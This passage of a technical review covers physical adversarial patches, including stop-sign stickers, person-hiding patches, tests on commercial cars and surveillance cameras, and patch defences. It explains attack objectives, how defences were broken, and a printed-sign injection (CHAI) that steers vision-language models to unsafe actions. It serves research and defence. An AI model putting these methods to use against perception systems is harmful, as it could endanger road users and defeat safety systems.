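| Movable, valid pixel values | 28.3% | 74.1% | 78.9% |

"Unrestricted" patches contain pixel values outside the range an image file can store. They can't be printed, so only the last row bears on a physical attack. The figures in the first row are less certain because the paper gives the number of trials as 110 in one place and 100 in another.

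The 2% in these trials is consistent with the 10% in Brown and colleagues' curve because the test conditions differed. Karmon and colleagues kept the patch upright and at one size, and built each patch for a single network. Brown and colleagues' patch had to work when rotated and resized, and they also tested it on networks they had not used to build it.

The results depended heavily on both the target class and the class of the original picture. On pictures of a banana, the "baseball" patch gave its target an average score of 0.98, while the "volcano" patch gave its target only 0.06. Almost no patch worked well on pictures of an academic gown, where even the baseball patch averaged only 0.18. A tester who reports one target class can therefore get nearly any success rate, depending on the class chosen.

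### Stickers on a stop sign

Eykholt and colleagues took the attack to full-sized road signs. Their stickers are not adversarial patches in the strict sense, since the researchers computed them for one sign and for fixed places on it. The optimisation has much in common with the toaster's, however. It minimises the sum of three terms:

λ × size of the change within the mask + non-printability score + E[loss for the target label]

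The mask confines the change to areas shaped like stickers or graffiti. To place these areas, the researchers first let the change spread over the whole sign, with a penalty that favours altering few pixels, and noted where it was concentrated. They then recomputed the change with stickers in those spots. The average covers photographs of real signs from different distances and angles, and artificially cropped, brightened and distorted copies.

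The non-printability score, which they took from Sharif and colleagues, addresses the problem that Brown and colleagues left open. For each colour in the sticker, the program multiplies together that colour's distances from all the colours the printer can produce. The score is the sum of these products. A colour the printer can match exactly adds nothing to the score, because one of its distances is zero, which makes its product zero.

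They attacked two sign classifiers, LISA-CNN and GTSRB-CNN. In the laboratory, they photographed each sign from 15 positions, 5 to 40 feet away and at angles of up to 60 degrees. They counted a position only if the classifier recognised the unaltered sign from there. For the drive-by tests, they fixed a phone to a car, started filming about 250 feet from the sign and classified every tenth frame.

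| Altered stop sign | Network and target label | Laboratory | Drive-by frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poster of a stop sign with faint changes | LISA-CNN, "Speed Limit 45" | 100% | 100% |
| Stickers imitating "LOVE HATE" graffiti | LISA-CNN, "Speed Limit 45" | 66.7% | not reported |
| Black and white stickers | LISA-CNN, "Speed Limit 45" | 100% | 84.8% |
| Black and white stickers | GTSRB-CNN, "Speed Limit 80" | 80% | 87.5% |

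Some successes were narrow. From 5 feet away and 45 degrees to the side, LISA-CNN gave the sign with black and white stickers a probability of 0.37 for "Speed Limit 45" and 0.31 for "Stop". The graffiti stickers failed in five positions, all within 10 feet of the sign. Eykholt and colleagues expected a self-driving car to classify a series of frames and take a majority vote, so an attack could succeed despite a few failures like these. But frames from a single approach resemble each other closely, so success in 84.8% of frames does not mean that the attack would succeed on 84.8% of drives.

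Later descriptions sometimes claimed more than the experiment showed. The 2019 review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* states that the stickers can confuse an autonomous vehicle "from any distance and viewpoint". Eykholt and colleagues tested 15 positions and a straight approach, and did not use an autonomous vehicle.

### Why patches work

Brown and colleagues proposed that the patch works because it is salient. A photograph may show several things, but an ImageNet classifier has to give it one label, so in training the network learns to detect the most prominent item. On this account, the patch determines the label because it is far more prominent to the network than any real object. *Visual correspondence-based explanations improve AI robustness and human-AI team accuracy* (2022) repeats this explanation as if it were established. It is consistent with the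 weak result for the control, an ordinary picture of a toaster, which the network evidently treats as weaker evidence of a toaster than the patch. But if "salient" means only "has a large effect on the answer", the explanation just restates the result.

Karmon and colleagues tested whether the network's error centred on the patch. They took 2,800 pictures with patches in the corner and used gradient steps over the whole picture to push the network away from its wrong answer. If the error centred on the patch, the largest corrections should fall there. They looked for the 42-by-42 square with the most correction and checked whether it overlapped the patch. When they ranked squares by the largest single correction, the top square overlapped the patch in 0.4% to 0.7% of cases. When they ranked squares by the sum of corrections, it did so in less than 0.2% of cases for unrestricted patches and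 a little over 5% for patches with valid pixel values. A square placed at random would touch the patch about 2.7% of the time, so the corrections were not concentrated on it.

This is evidence against the simplest form of the salience account, though weaker evidence than Karmon and colleagues suggest. The gradient measures how much a further change to a pixel would help, not how much the pixel has already contributed. In the linear example, the ten patch pixels caused all of the error, yet if a pixel outside the patch had a weight of 0.9, the gradient would be largest there. The test shows that gradient maps are a poor way to find a patch, but not whether the patch dominates the network's decision.

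Another possible explanation is the size of receptive fields. A unit's receptive field is the part of the picture that can affect it. In deep networks these fields are often large, so a small patch can disturb many internal features, including some that mainly respond to objects elsewhere in the picture. None of the 2017–2018 experiments described here tested this. A proper test would compare networks that differ in little besides receptive field size. Large fields cannot be the whole explanation. In the linear example, each pixel contributes a separate term to the score, yet the patch still outweighs the rest of the picture because nothing limits how much its ten terms can add.

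The patches that Karmon and colleagues produced often looked like miniature versions of the target, with fur, eyes or beaks. They conjectured that classes recognisable from local detail, such as a baseball, are easier targets than classes that depend on overall shape, such as a volcano, but they had tried only 14 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes as targets. This pattern would fit a network that adds up local evidence regardless of whether the parts form a coherent object.

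### Conditions that favoured the attacker

The highest success rates all came from white-box tests. Eykholt and colleagues defended white-box testing by arguing that an attacker could reverse-engineer a close copy of a vehicle's model, but they did not try this, and they left black-box attacks as an open question.

They had also built both sign classifiers themselves. LISA-CNN had only three convolutional layers (the layers that scan a picture for local patterns) and distinguished 17 types of American sign. With no attack, it classified 91% of its test pictures correctly. GTSRB-CNN, at 95.7%, used a published design and German data in which the researchers had replaced the stop signs with American ones. Neither ran in a commercial car. Weak classifiers don't fully explain the results, however, because a sticker on a microwave oven made the standard Inception v3 network output "phone" in 9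 of 10 positions, and one on a coffee mug made it output "cash machine" in 10 of 14. The researchers photographed the oven from at most 20 feet away and the mug from at most 32 inches.

Manual cropping also helped the attacker. Before classification, the researchers cut the sign out of each picture by hand so that it matched the pictures used to compute the stickers. With random crops that kept most of the sign in view, the black and white stickers produced the target label in 70% of cases on LISA-CNN and 60% on GTSRB-CNN, down from 100% and 80% in the laboratory. The networks still mislabeled the sign in 90% and 100% of cases, respectively, and any wrong label for a stop sign is dangerous.

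The physical conditions were mild. The car drove along a straight track at no more than 20 miles an hour. The light varied between indoor and outdoor tests, but the researchers did not control it or test its effect separately. Brown and colleagues' notebook rotates the patch only within the plane of the picture and does not tilt it away from the camera or change the lighting, so their curves don't measure how well a sticker works when seen from the side or in shadow.

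Every network in these tests received a picture and had to name one thing in it. A car's camera system must first find the sign in a wide view of the street, using an object detector. *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) used data from Eykholt's team and reported that the stickers did not fool detectors. Eykholt's team responded within about two months with *Note on Attacking Object Detectors with Adversarial Stickers* (2017), which extended the method to a detector called YOLO.

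## Patch tests on roads, clothing and commercial products, 2018–2026

### Object detectors and what the attacker minimises

A classifier gives a whole picture one label. An object detector also locates each object, and it outputs a list of boxes, each with a label and a confidence score between 0 and 1. To do this, it scores many overlapping regions, discards those below a threshold and merges duplicates. The toaster patch fails against object detectors. According to *DPatch* (2018), it fails because Faster R-CNN, a widely used detector, classifies about 20,000 regions in each picture, far more than a patch built for a classifier can affect.

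An attacker who wants to hide an object has to bring down the highest score that any box gives it:

minimise E[highest score for the object among all boxes]

E is again the average over pictures, positions and viewing conditions. Suppose that three boxes cover a pedestrian, with "person" scores of 0.92, 0.85 and 0.40, and that the threshold is 0.50. If a patch cuts only the first score, to 0.10, the detector still reports a person because the second score is above the threshold. A hiding attack must therefore keep every score below the threshold. An appearing attack, which makes the detector report something that isn't there, is easier because it needs only one box above the threshold. According to the survey *Adversarial Patch Attacks and Defences in Vision-Based Tasks* (2022), Song and colleagues gave the first physical demonstration of both attacks, on stop signs, building on Eykholt and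 colleagues' sticker method.

### DPatch, the person patch and the T-shirt

The DPatch researchers trained a patch as small as 40 by 40 pixels to disrupt both the positions and the labels of the boxes a detector draws around objects. In the untargeted version, the detector no longer finds the real objects. In the targeted version, it detects the patch and ignores everything else. Such tests usually measure average precision, which combines how many real objects a detector finds with how many of its boxes are right. A table of earlier attacks in *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection* (MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and colleagues, 2026) shows that DPatch's untargeted version reduced average precision from 65.7% to zero, averaged over all object types.

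DPatch has no physical result for comparison. *On Physical Adversarial Patches for Object Detection* (2019) points out that DPatch's pixel values were not limited to the valid range, so the patch could not be printed as computed. The same paper describes patches that stay within the range and suppress the detection of objects in the scene without overlapping them.

Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé (2019) printed a patch 40 centimetres square for a person to hold in front of the body to hide from surveillance software. According to a table by MohajerAnsari and colleagues, the patch cut average precision for detecting people from 100% to 25.5% on YOLOv2, a fast detector. No ordinary detector scores 100%, so Thys and colleagues probably measured YOLOv2 against its own output on the same pictures without the patch. The printed patch also lowered the detector's confidence in front of a real camera,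 but only when it covered the torso. The table gives no physical success rate for this patch. It lists a rate of 93% at one metre for Brown and colleagues' sticker, although Brown and colleagues reported no such rate, so the table's other second-hand figures are less certain too.

A patch on a T-shirt is easier to carry than one on a rigid board, but it distorts when the cloth bends. To measure this distortion, researchers from Northeastern University, IBM and MIT filmed people wearing a T-shirt printed with a checkerboard and used the squares to work out how the cloth stretched and folded in each frame. A program could then distort a candidate pattern in the same way, paste it into the video and adjust it until YOLOv2 or Faster R-CNN missed the wearer. Thalen reports in *This T-shirt fools AI into thinking you're invisible* that a shirt printed with the resulting pattern still worked when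 wrinkled, though not perfectly.

In these tests, the detector failed to draw a box around the wearer. He was still plainly visible on the video, so a guard watching the screen would have seen him. An alarm might have failed to sound, depending on the software that used the detector's output.

### Why digital results shrink outdoors

A printed pattern covers fewer pixels in the detector's image as distance increases, but the attack's success does not decline steadily. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) printed stickers to hide a stop sign from detectors, using three published methods: RP2, in the detector version of Eykholt and colleagues' method, and the later SIB and FTE. The tests were white-box, and the table shows the share of video frames in which the detector missed the sign.

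| Distance to the sign | RP2 | SIB | FTE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–5 m | 41.8% | 84.6% | 88.9% |
| 5–10 m | 10.0% | 56.6% | 57.1% |
| 10–15 m | 23.8% | 82.0% | 13.6% |
| 15–20 m | 65.4% | 99.2% | 3.1% |
| 20–25 m | 99.9% | 100% | 47.8% |
| 25–30 m | 100% | 100% | 74.5% |
| Average | 56.8% | 87.1% | 47.5% |

The RP2 stickers worked perfectly at 25 metres and hardly at all at 8, while FTE was least effective at intermediate distances. Photographing the sign from only one distance could therefore have produced almost any success rate.

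Viewing angle, lighting and printing weaken these patterns, as they do stickers made for classifiers. On a moving target, the pattern also blurs, and part of it is hidden when the target turns.

Many systems also track objects from frame to frame. A tracker typically keeps a record of an object for up to about three seconds after the detector last found it, which is 60 frames at 20 frames a second. If a patch hides a person in 90% of frames, the detector would still find the person in about six of those 60, so the tracker might never lose track of the person.

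### The APRICOT photographs and the REAP signs

Two public collections let researchers study these effects without printing their own patches. *APRICOT* (2019) consists of photographs of printed patches in real scenes. The patches are appearing attacks, built to make three detectors report objects of ten types that are not there. *Segment and Complete* (2021) provides the second collection, which adds precise outlines of the patches to the *APRICOT* photographs. It counts 1,011 photographs of 60 patches, with 138 photographs of six patches for developing a defence and 873 of the other 54 for testing it.

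A claim about patches in general rests on 54 examples, because 17 photographs of the same patch are not independent trials. The photographs are also fixed, and the patches in them were designed to fool particular detectors from 2019. A newer detector that resists these patches may still fail against one designed for it.

*REAP* (Hingun, 2022) is a benchmark of over 14,000 road signs in real street photographs. A program draws the patch onto each sign with the right tilt, position and lighting. Testers can run new attacks on any detector, but the patches are never printed. Hingun found that patches may be a smaller threat than earlier work suggested, and that success in simpler digital tests, which ignore many of these conditions, did not predict success in the realistic ones. The second finding is more useful to testers because it means they cannot estimate physical success by applying a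 fixed correction to a simple digital score.

### Traffic-sign recognition in commercial cars

*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) describes what its researchers call the first successful physical attack on a commercial classification system. They altered whole speed-limit signs, trying to keep the changes hard to notice, and report that a car's sign reader consistently misread them in real driving. Later tests also used only one car model each, and in one of those tests the researchers did not name the model.

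Wang and colleagues, whose paper appeared at the NDSS security conference in 2025, tested four cars from a list of five: Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson, all from model year 2023 or 2024. To protect the manufacturers, the researchers do not say which four they used or which result belongs to which car. Two cars recognised stop signs and three recognised speed-limit signs, including one that recognised both, so there were five functions to attack.

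The attacks were black-box, so the researchers built stickers against two publicly available detectors, YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN, and hoped that they would also work on the cars. No code was available for RP2, SIB or FTE, so they rebuilt all three after consulting the original authors. Their versions came close to the published success rates for RP2 and FTE and exceeded the one for SIB. They tested all 30 combinations of three methods, two detectors and five functions, driving past the sign three times for each at 5 miles an hour on the roof of a car park, in afternoon sun. An attack succeeded if the car did not display a stop sign before passing it, or a speed-limit sign while passing it, which is when the driver needed the information.

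All five functions worked every time on unaltered signs. Of the 30 attacks, 28 never succeeded and two succeeded in all three runs. Both successful attacks were on the stop-sign function of the one car that read both types of sign. No attack worked on that car's speed-limit function. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers' black-box tests.

The published success rates did not predict which attacks would do better on these cars. FTE had the highest rate, 89.8%, and its paper reported success against a commercial car, but it failed on all four cars here. RP2 produced one of the two complete successes despite having the lowest rate, 18.9%.

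With only three runs, a result of zero successes is weak evidence that an attack doesn't work, because an attack that works half the time would fail all three runs in one test out of eight. The researchers explain that 30 runs per sign would have taken at least ten hours, during which the light would have changed. They also estimate that the results apply to at least 33.2% of sign-reading systems sold in the United States in 2023. The tests don't support that figure as a minimum, because it counts every car sold by all five brands on the list, and the researchers tested only one model from each of four.

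In these tests, the error was a missing stop symbol on the car's display. A person drove the car throughout, and nobody tested whether a car that stops by itself would have run the sign. The missing symbol is still a safety fault if the driver relies on it, but an attentive driver can see a stop sign with stickers on it.

### How a car's memory changes the outcome

Wang and colleagues suspected that part of the gap came from how the cars store what they detect. They parked each car, placed a sign in view for one or three seconds, removed it, waited up to a minute and then drove past the spot where it had stood. Three of the four cars still behaved as if the sign were there. Those three had stored the sign's type and position, and cleared the record only after passing the spot.

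This memory makes hiding harder, because a single lapse is enough for the car to store the sign. It makes appearing attacks easier for the same reason. Let m be the number of chances the car has to memorise a sign on its approach. If the detector can see the sign from 30 metres, the car travels at 25 miles an hour and half a second is enough to store a sign, m is about 5. If an attack succeeds with the same probability f at each chance, then

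hiding succeeds with probability f^m

appearing succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − f)^m

With f = 0.5 and m = 5, the hiding attack succeeds 3% of the time and the appearing attack 97%. A conventional test that averages over frames would report a 50% success rate for both.

When f varies with distance, the researchers multiply the rates for the different stretches of road. Averaged over several speeds and memorisation times, this lowers the white-box results in the table above from 56.8% to 6.6% for RP2, from 87.1% to 45.1% for SIB and from 47.5% to 5.2% for FTE. In black-box tests on six other detectors, the average for the three methods falls from 39.1% to 12.6%. Accounting for memory can also reverse the ranking of attacks. SIB's hiding attack looked about three times as effective as its appearing attack in the white-box frame averages, but with memory included, the appearing attack succeeds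 87.6% of the time.

These figures were calculated by multiplying the chances at each moment as if they were independent. On a real approach the sticker, the light and the detector stay the same, so a car that misses a sign at one moment is more likely to miss it at the next. The calculation therefore understates the success of hiding attacks and overstates that of appearing attacks. The road tests support this, since every combination succeeded in either none or all of its three trials.

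Memory also does not explain which cars resisted. The attacks fooled only one car, which had memory, and never fooled the only car without it. Wang and colleagues call memory one possible major factor but do not explain why the fooled car's stop-sign function was so vulnerable. The cars' detectors presumably differ in ways that outsiders cannot see.

### Black-box patches under a query budget

In the car tests, the attacker built the stickers elsewhere and never saw the target's output. MohajerAnsari and colleagues studied an attacker who can send the detector up to a fixed number of pictures and read the scores it returns. Their program tries small random changes to a patch, keeps those that lower the score, learns which positions are promising and enlarges the patch only when the score stops falling.

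The attack counted as a success only if the score of the picture's main object fell by at least 0.25 and ended at 0.10 or below. It succeeded on 77.5% of pictures with YOLOv5, 89.7% with Faster R-CNN and 59.1% with YOLOS, a newer transformer-based design. The typical patch covered about 8% of the picture for YOLOv5 and YOLOS and under 1% for Faster R-CNN.

The number of queries the attack needs is less clear. One table in the paper gives a median of 1,079 for YOLOv5 and another gives 49, for what appears to be the same configuration. The paper claims a more than thousandfold improvement over an earlier attack that needed about 110,000 queries. That is true if the median is 49, but if it is 1,079 the improvement is about a hundredfold. If a defender allows one query a minute, the median attack would take 49 minutes by the first figure and about 18 hours by the second.

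The researchers also printed one patch, made for a bottle, and photographed it four times from about half a metre. YOLOv5 labelled the original bottle "chair" in one photograph and "tvmonitor" in the other. It still labelled two new bottles "bottle", with scores of 0.41 and 0.81, but misplaced the bounding boxes. These four photographs show little more than that a printed patch can work.

Suppressing a label may not change how the system that uses it behaves. In one of the paper's examples, a patch changes "bicycle" to "motorbike", but a car that brakes for both would still brake.

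### Stripes that mislead stereo depth

Some vehicles and robots judge distance with two cameras side by side. The software finds the same point in both pictures and measures how far it has shifted from one to the other:

distance = focal length × spacing of the cameras / shift

With a focal length of 1,000 pixels and cameras 0.3 metres apart, a shift of 15 pixels puts an object 20 metres away. If the object carries identical stripes that repeat every 10 pixels, the software can match a stripe with the next one along. It then measures a shift of 25 pixels and puts the object at 12 metres. A mismatch in the other direction gives a shift of 5 pixels and a distance of 60 metres.

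The University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026) describes tests by Sara Rampazzi's team and two Japanese universities, which found that such patterns cause errors in several sensors, conventional algorithms and AI models. In a driving test, they projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a car, and the following vehicle's perception system measured part of the car as closer than it was, by enough to trigger automatic braking. The announcement gives no success rates and does not make clear how often a vehicle braked, but it connects the measurement error to a dangerous response, which most patch tests do not.

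Rampazzi stresses that this fault can occur without an attacker, because fences and other regular objects already have such patterns. Operators therefore have reason to test for it even if they consider sabotage unlikely.

### The patterned car and patterned clothing

Flock Safety sells roadside cameras that read number plates and record details such as a car's make and colour. On 7 August 2026, at the Def Con security conference in Las Vegas, Bill Swearingen presented noRecognition, a project that generates patterns to defeat the software behind such cameras. He and the video channel Donut Media had covered a 2009 Toyota Yaris in one of these patterns and driven it past a Flock camera. "We proved it was effective", he said, as quoted in TechSpot's *A cybersecurity researcher covered a Toyota in an AI-generated pattern* (2026).

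Carscoops (2026) reports that, in the film of the test, the camera identified the unwrapped Yaris as a vehicle with over 90% confidence. With the pattern on the bodywork alone, the camera still detected the car, and at some moments the pattern seemed to have no effect. The camera failed to trigger only when the team covered the windows as well. Swearingen says it saves no picture if its confidence is below 75%, but he is the only source for this threshold.

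If that account is right, the test covered the whole system, because the camera is meant to record passing cars and did not record this one. But covering the windows in the final step both extended the pattern and removed a feature by which a detector may recognise a car. A plain wrap over the body and windows would have separated these effects, but Carscoops mentions no such control. Swearingen describes using one for clothing in Startland News' *No Recognition* (2026), where he starts with pictures of people in plain clothes and then changes only the pattern.

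According to TechSpot, he claims to have run about 31 million laboratory tests and found patterns that defeat all 11 open-source detection algorithms he tried, though not necessarily one pattern that defeats all 11. He told Fast Company Middle East that beating a single model was "a solved problem for me" and that he was still looking for a pattern that works on many at once. Centrum.cz's *Vzor vytištěný na fólii ošálí AI v dopravních kamerách*, a Czech report written before the film came out, notes that the physical evidence was one test on one camera, with no independent audit or published logs. The film partly answers that objection, but it shows only one car.

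There is less evidence that patterned clothing works. In 404 Media's *This 'Digital Camouflage' Shirt Confuses AI-Powered Surveillance Cameras*, a reporter held a shirt by the artist Simon Weckert in front of himself and watched the "person" box vanish from a live screen, then return when he took the shirt away. Chance is unlikely to explain both changes, but he was not wearing the shirt, and the artist chose the camera, so the demonstration is little evidence about other cameras. Schneier on Security's *Adversarial Clothing Designed to Fool Facial Recognition Systems* (2026) calls such products mostly "security theater" and states that there is no reason to trust them without serious testing. That seems right for anyone whose safety depends on not being recognised, because a buyer cannot see which model a camera runs and the operator can replace it without notice.

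### Patches and printed text against vision-language models

Unlike a classifier, a vision-language model responds to a picture and a text prompt by writing text, so its designers cannot list every possible output in advance. NVIDIA's *Updating Classifier Evasion for Vision Language Models* shows this with PaliGemma 2, an openly available model, and a photograph of a red traffic light. Asked whether to stop or go, the model answered "stop". After a white-box attack slightly altered the picture, it answered "go". Another version of the attack produced "eject", which a developer of traffic software would be unlikely to plan for.

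NVIDIA's engineers also confined the attack to a white square that imitated a sticker. They consider these patches too brittle to work as real stickers, because success depended on exact placement and on lighting and camera noise. They suggest that training patches under varied conditions would help, as it did for earlier patches, but they report no physical trial. The test ended with the model's wrong word, and no vehicle acted on it.

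The Decoder's *A printed sign can hijack a self-driving car* reports on CHAI, an attack by Luis Burbano and colleagues that places a printed command in the camera's view. The researchers optimise both the wording and the appearance of the sign, and the model treats the text as an instruction. Unlike NVIDIA's patch, one such sign can work on scenes not used to design it. Commands in Chinese and Spanish also worked.

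The success rates measure different kinds of failure. For DriveLM and CloudTrack, they count wrong outputs. DriveLM, a driving model, gave the attacker's answer in 81.8% of tests. In one test, it chose to turn left while people were crossing, although it still recognised the pedestrians. CloudTrack, which follows objects from a drone, mistook a civilian car with a sign reading "POLICE SANTA CRUZ" for a police car, and attacks on it succeeded 95.5% of the time. Attacks on a drone that had to choose between an empty roof and a crowded one succeeded 68.1% of the time in a first simulation and 92% in a simulator where the model's choices controlled the flight. Attacks using printed signs on a small robot vehicle succeeded over 87% of the time. In the last two tests, the system took the wrong action, though the "self-driving car" in the headline was not a production car on a road.

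### Which of these tests used adversarial patches

Much of the work since 2018 does not meet the strict definition of an adversarial patch, often because the pattern works only in one place or on one object. Its success rates are therefore not directly comparable with those of the toaster patch.

| Test | Strict patch? | Furthest effect shown |
|---|---|---|
| *DPatch* | Yes, on screen only | Missing or false boxes |
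| Person patch and T-shirt | Nearly; made for the torso | Missing "person" box on video |
| *APRICOT* | Yes | False boxes in photographs |
| Stickers in Wang and colleagues | No; made for one type of sign | No sign on the car's display |
| Query-limited attack in MohajerAnsari and colleagues | No; a new patch for each picture | Missing or wrong label |
| Stereo patterns from University of Florida | No; a regular pattern that also occurs by chance | Depth error large enough to trigger braking |
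| Patterned Yaris | No; it covers the whole car | Camera did not trigger |
| White square from NVIDIA | No; it needs one exact position | Wrong word |
| CHAI signs | No; the model reads them as commands | Wrong action by a simulated drone and a robot vehicle |

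## Patch defences without a proof, 2018–2026

Researchers have tried three main ways to protect a vision system from patches. A program can smooth or mask suspicious regions before the model receives the picture. A separate, larger model can detect the patch so that a program can remove it. The developer can also train the vision model on attacked pictures. Unlike certified methods, these defences come with no proof. The evidence for them is that certain attacks failed, and its value depends on how strong those attacks were.

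### Smoothing and masking suspicious regions

An optimised patch usually looks like dense, high-contrast noise. Naseer, Khan and Porikli (2018), in *Local Gradients Smoothing*, used this to find and weaken it:

1. Measure how sharply each pixel differs from its neighbours, and scale the result, g, to run from 0 to 1.
2. Divide the picture into overlapping blocks of 15 by 15 pixels, and set g to zero in every block where its average is 0.1 or less.
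3. Multiply each pixel by 1 − λg, with λ = 2.3 and the multiplier never below 0.

A pixel with g = 0.2 keeps 54% of its brightness, and one with g above 0.43 turns black. In tests on ImageNet pictures, Inception v3 labelled 75.6% correctly when there was no attack. A LaVAN patch covering 2% of the picture cut accuracy to 11.0%, and smoothing raised it to 70.9%. On clean pictures, smoothing lowered accuracy by about 4.6 percentage points.

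Digital watermarking, which Jamie Hayes published in the same year, masks the region that most influences the classifier's answer. In a clean picture, that region is often the object itself, so in Naseer and colleagues' tests the classifier with this defence was less accurate on clean pictures (52.8%) than on pictures with a patch (67.7%).

*Segment and Complete* (SAC) replaces such fixed rules with a segmenter, a network that marks the pixels it assigns to a patch. The researchers trained it first on attacked pictures and then on patches optimised to evade it. To complete the patch's shape, a second program tries squares of several sizes at every position and blacks out each one that differs from the marked area by at most a fraction γ of the square's own area. If the patch is a square of one of those sizes and the segmenter's errors stay within that limit, the program is guaranteed to cover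 the whole patch. With an illustrative γ of 0.3, it would still cover a patch of 100 by 100 pixels if the segmenter mislabelled 3,000 pixels. The guarantee does not hold if an attacker causes more errors than the limit allows, and it does not extend to whether the detector then finds the objects.

On COCO, a standard collection of everyday scenes, patches of this size cut average precision from 49.0% to 14.4%. SAC restored it to 45.0%, with no loss on clean pictures. On the printed patches in the APRICOT photographs, SAC lowered the targeted attack success rate from 7.97% to 2.17%. The APRICOT result is weaker evidence because these patches rarely succeeded even without a defence.

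*PatchZero* (Xu, Xiao and colleagues, 2022) also marks patch pixels, but repaints them with the average pixel value. It trains the patch finder in two stages to prepare it for adaptive attacks, and leaves the classifier or object detector unchanged.

### How Chiang and colleagues broke the early defences

Naseer and colleagues tested the smoothing against an attacker who knew about it. The attack ran the smoothing step normally but computed the gradient as if that step had left the picture unchanged. Researchers use this shortcut, known as BPDA, when they cannot compute a defence's gradient exactly. The attack succeeded in 18% of trials, compared with 88% without the defence.

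In *Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches* (2020), Chiang, Ni and colleagues instead computed the gradient through the smoothing itself, and used backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) to attack digital watermarking. The table shows accuracy under attack, including some results on CIFAR-10, a dataset of 32-by-32-pixel images.

| Pictures, patch size and defence | No defence | Attacker ignores the defence | Attacker knows the defence |
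|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 2%, smoothing | 11% | 78% | 14% |
| ImageNet, 4%, smoothing | 1% | 71% | 3% |
| ImageNet, 2%, watermarking | not reported | 56% | 13% |
| CIFAR-10, 2.5%, smoothing | 0.4% | 22.1% | 0.5% |
| CIFAR-10, 2.5%, watermarking | 0.4% | 59.3% | 15.6% |

The two ImageNet figures without a defence come from Naseer and colleagues, who used the same network and patch sizes. By this comparison, an attacker who knew about the smoothing removed nearly all of its benefit, even though Chiang and colleagues allowed patches only in the corners.

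A simplified example suggests why the exact gradient worked so much better than the shortcut. Suppose a patch pixel has a neighbour fixed at 0.5, g is the difference between them, and a brighter pixel helps the attack. If the attacker raises the pixel to 1, g is 0.5 and the smoothing turns the pixel black. If he leaves it at 0.5, the smoothing doesn't change it. The shortcut ignores the smoothing and keeps raising the pixel towards 1, where it has no effect. The exact gradient includes the penalty for contrast. If the neighbour also belongs to the patch, the attacker can brighten both pixels together without losing any brightness, which makes the patch smoother.

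The studies also defined success differently. Naseer and colleagues counted an attack only if it produced the attacker's chosen label, while Chiang and colleagues counted any wrong label, which is easier to achieve. Both groups could fairly say they tested against a white-box attacker who knew the defence, but they reached opposite conclusions about it.

*Minority Reports Defense* (2020), which proposes a certified alternative, points out that digital watermarking has a more general weakness, because any attack that fools the rule for finding the patch could defeat the defence.

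### Larger models that find the patch

Later defences used larger models to find patches. PAD uses SAM, a general-purpose network that outlines the things in a picture, and looks for regions whose content differs from their surroundings. It removes those regions and passes the rest of the picture to the object detector. NAPGuard uses an object detector trained to find patches as another kind of object. Its training emphasises naturalistic patches, which look like ordinary pictures, such as a cartoon or a picture of a dog.

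The studies that introduced these defences used different attacks, settings and patch positions, so their scores were hard to compare. In *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025) ran a common test, using 13 attack methods against 11 detectors to build 94 patches. They pasted these into pictures from COCO and INRIA-Person, a collection of pedestrian photographs, to make 94,000 attacked pictures. The attacker knew the detector but not the defence. The table shows average precision for detecting people under hiding attacks.

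| Defence | Mean over all detectors | Worst case | Time per picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.7% | not reported | none |
| NutNet | 76.5% | 55.8% | 0.07 s |
| PAD | 76.1% | 41.0% | about 30 s |
| NAPGuard | 75.9% | 46.9% | 0.46 s |
| Local gradient smoothing | 71.6% | 29.6% | 0.83 s |
| Ad-YOLO | 63.1% | 26.6% | 0.06 s |
| SAC | 60.9% | 20.6% | 0.04 s |
| Jedi | 58.9% | 19.0% | 3.4 s |
| Zmask | 56.7% | 6.4% | 0.42 s |
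| DIFFender | 56.2% | 12.0% | 12 s |

NutNet and DIFFender use generative models, which learn what ordinary pictures look like, to find areas that don't fit. The mean scores of the top three defences differ by only 0.6 points, too little to rank them, but their worst-case scores differ by up to 15 points. Live video at 20 frames a second allows 0.05 seconds per frame, and only SAC is that fast on the researchers' hardware.

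Finding the patch accurately did not guarantee good protection. NAPGuard located patches far more precisely than any other defence, but attacks succeeded least often against NutNet, which was only average at locating them. One likely reason is that a mask can miss part of a patch, or cover some background, and still let the object detector find the person. A tester therefore has to measure the detector's final output as well as the quality of the mask.

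### The physical test and the people whom PAD masked

Zheng and colleagues also printed 30 of the patches and took 540 frames of them with a phone at three, six and nine metres, under five light levels and from up to 90 degrees to either side. The attacks weakened with distance, and average precision rose from about 60% at close range to 85% at nine metres. The defences did worst within 30 degrees of straight ahead, where average precision was 30% to 50% lower than at other angles.

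The order of the defences changed, and PAD, which was second by mean score on the digital pictures, fell behind many of the others. Its masks showed that it found and removed the patches but also tended to mistake people for patches. It then removed the person from the picture, so the object detector could not detect them, which was the result the attacker wanted.

This error is plausible for a program that looks for regions unlike their surroundings, since a person in a street or corridor can also look unlike the surroundings. It could occur without any patch, just as digital watermarking removes the main object from clean pictures. An operator considering PAD should test it on people without patches, including people in bright or patterned clothes, and count how many the system stops detecting because of the defence.

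The physical test is small, with an average of 18 frames per patch. Three distances and five light levels already make 15 combinations, without counting changes in angle. The test can reveal a failure like PAD's, but it can't show how each patch behaves in each condition.

In a separate test with adaptive attacks, Zheng and colleagues found that PAD was largely unaffected, while SAC was easy to bypass. An attacker could get past local gradient smoothing by adding a penalty for rough patches to the attack's objective, as the two-pixel example would suggest. Zheng and colleagues attribute PAD's resistance to the complexity of SAM, which makes useful gradients hard to compute, and DIFFender's resistance to the randomness in its generative model.

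The lack of an exact gradient and the use of randomness are weak reasons to trust a defence. Chiang and colleagues had no exact gradient for digital watermarking either, but they broke it with a crude approximation. An attacker can deal with randomness by averaging over many draws, as expectation over transformation does for camera angles. PAD's slowness may also explain part of its result. At 30 seconds a picture, a 1,000-step attack on one picture takes more than eight hours, and a patch meant for many scenes takes far longer. That delay protects the system only against attackers who lack the time or computing power.

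### Adversarial training

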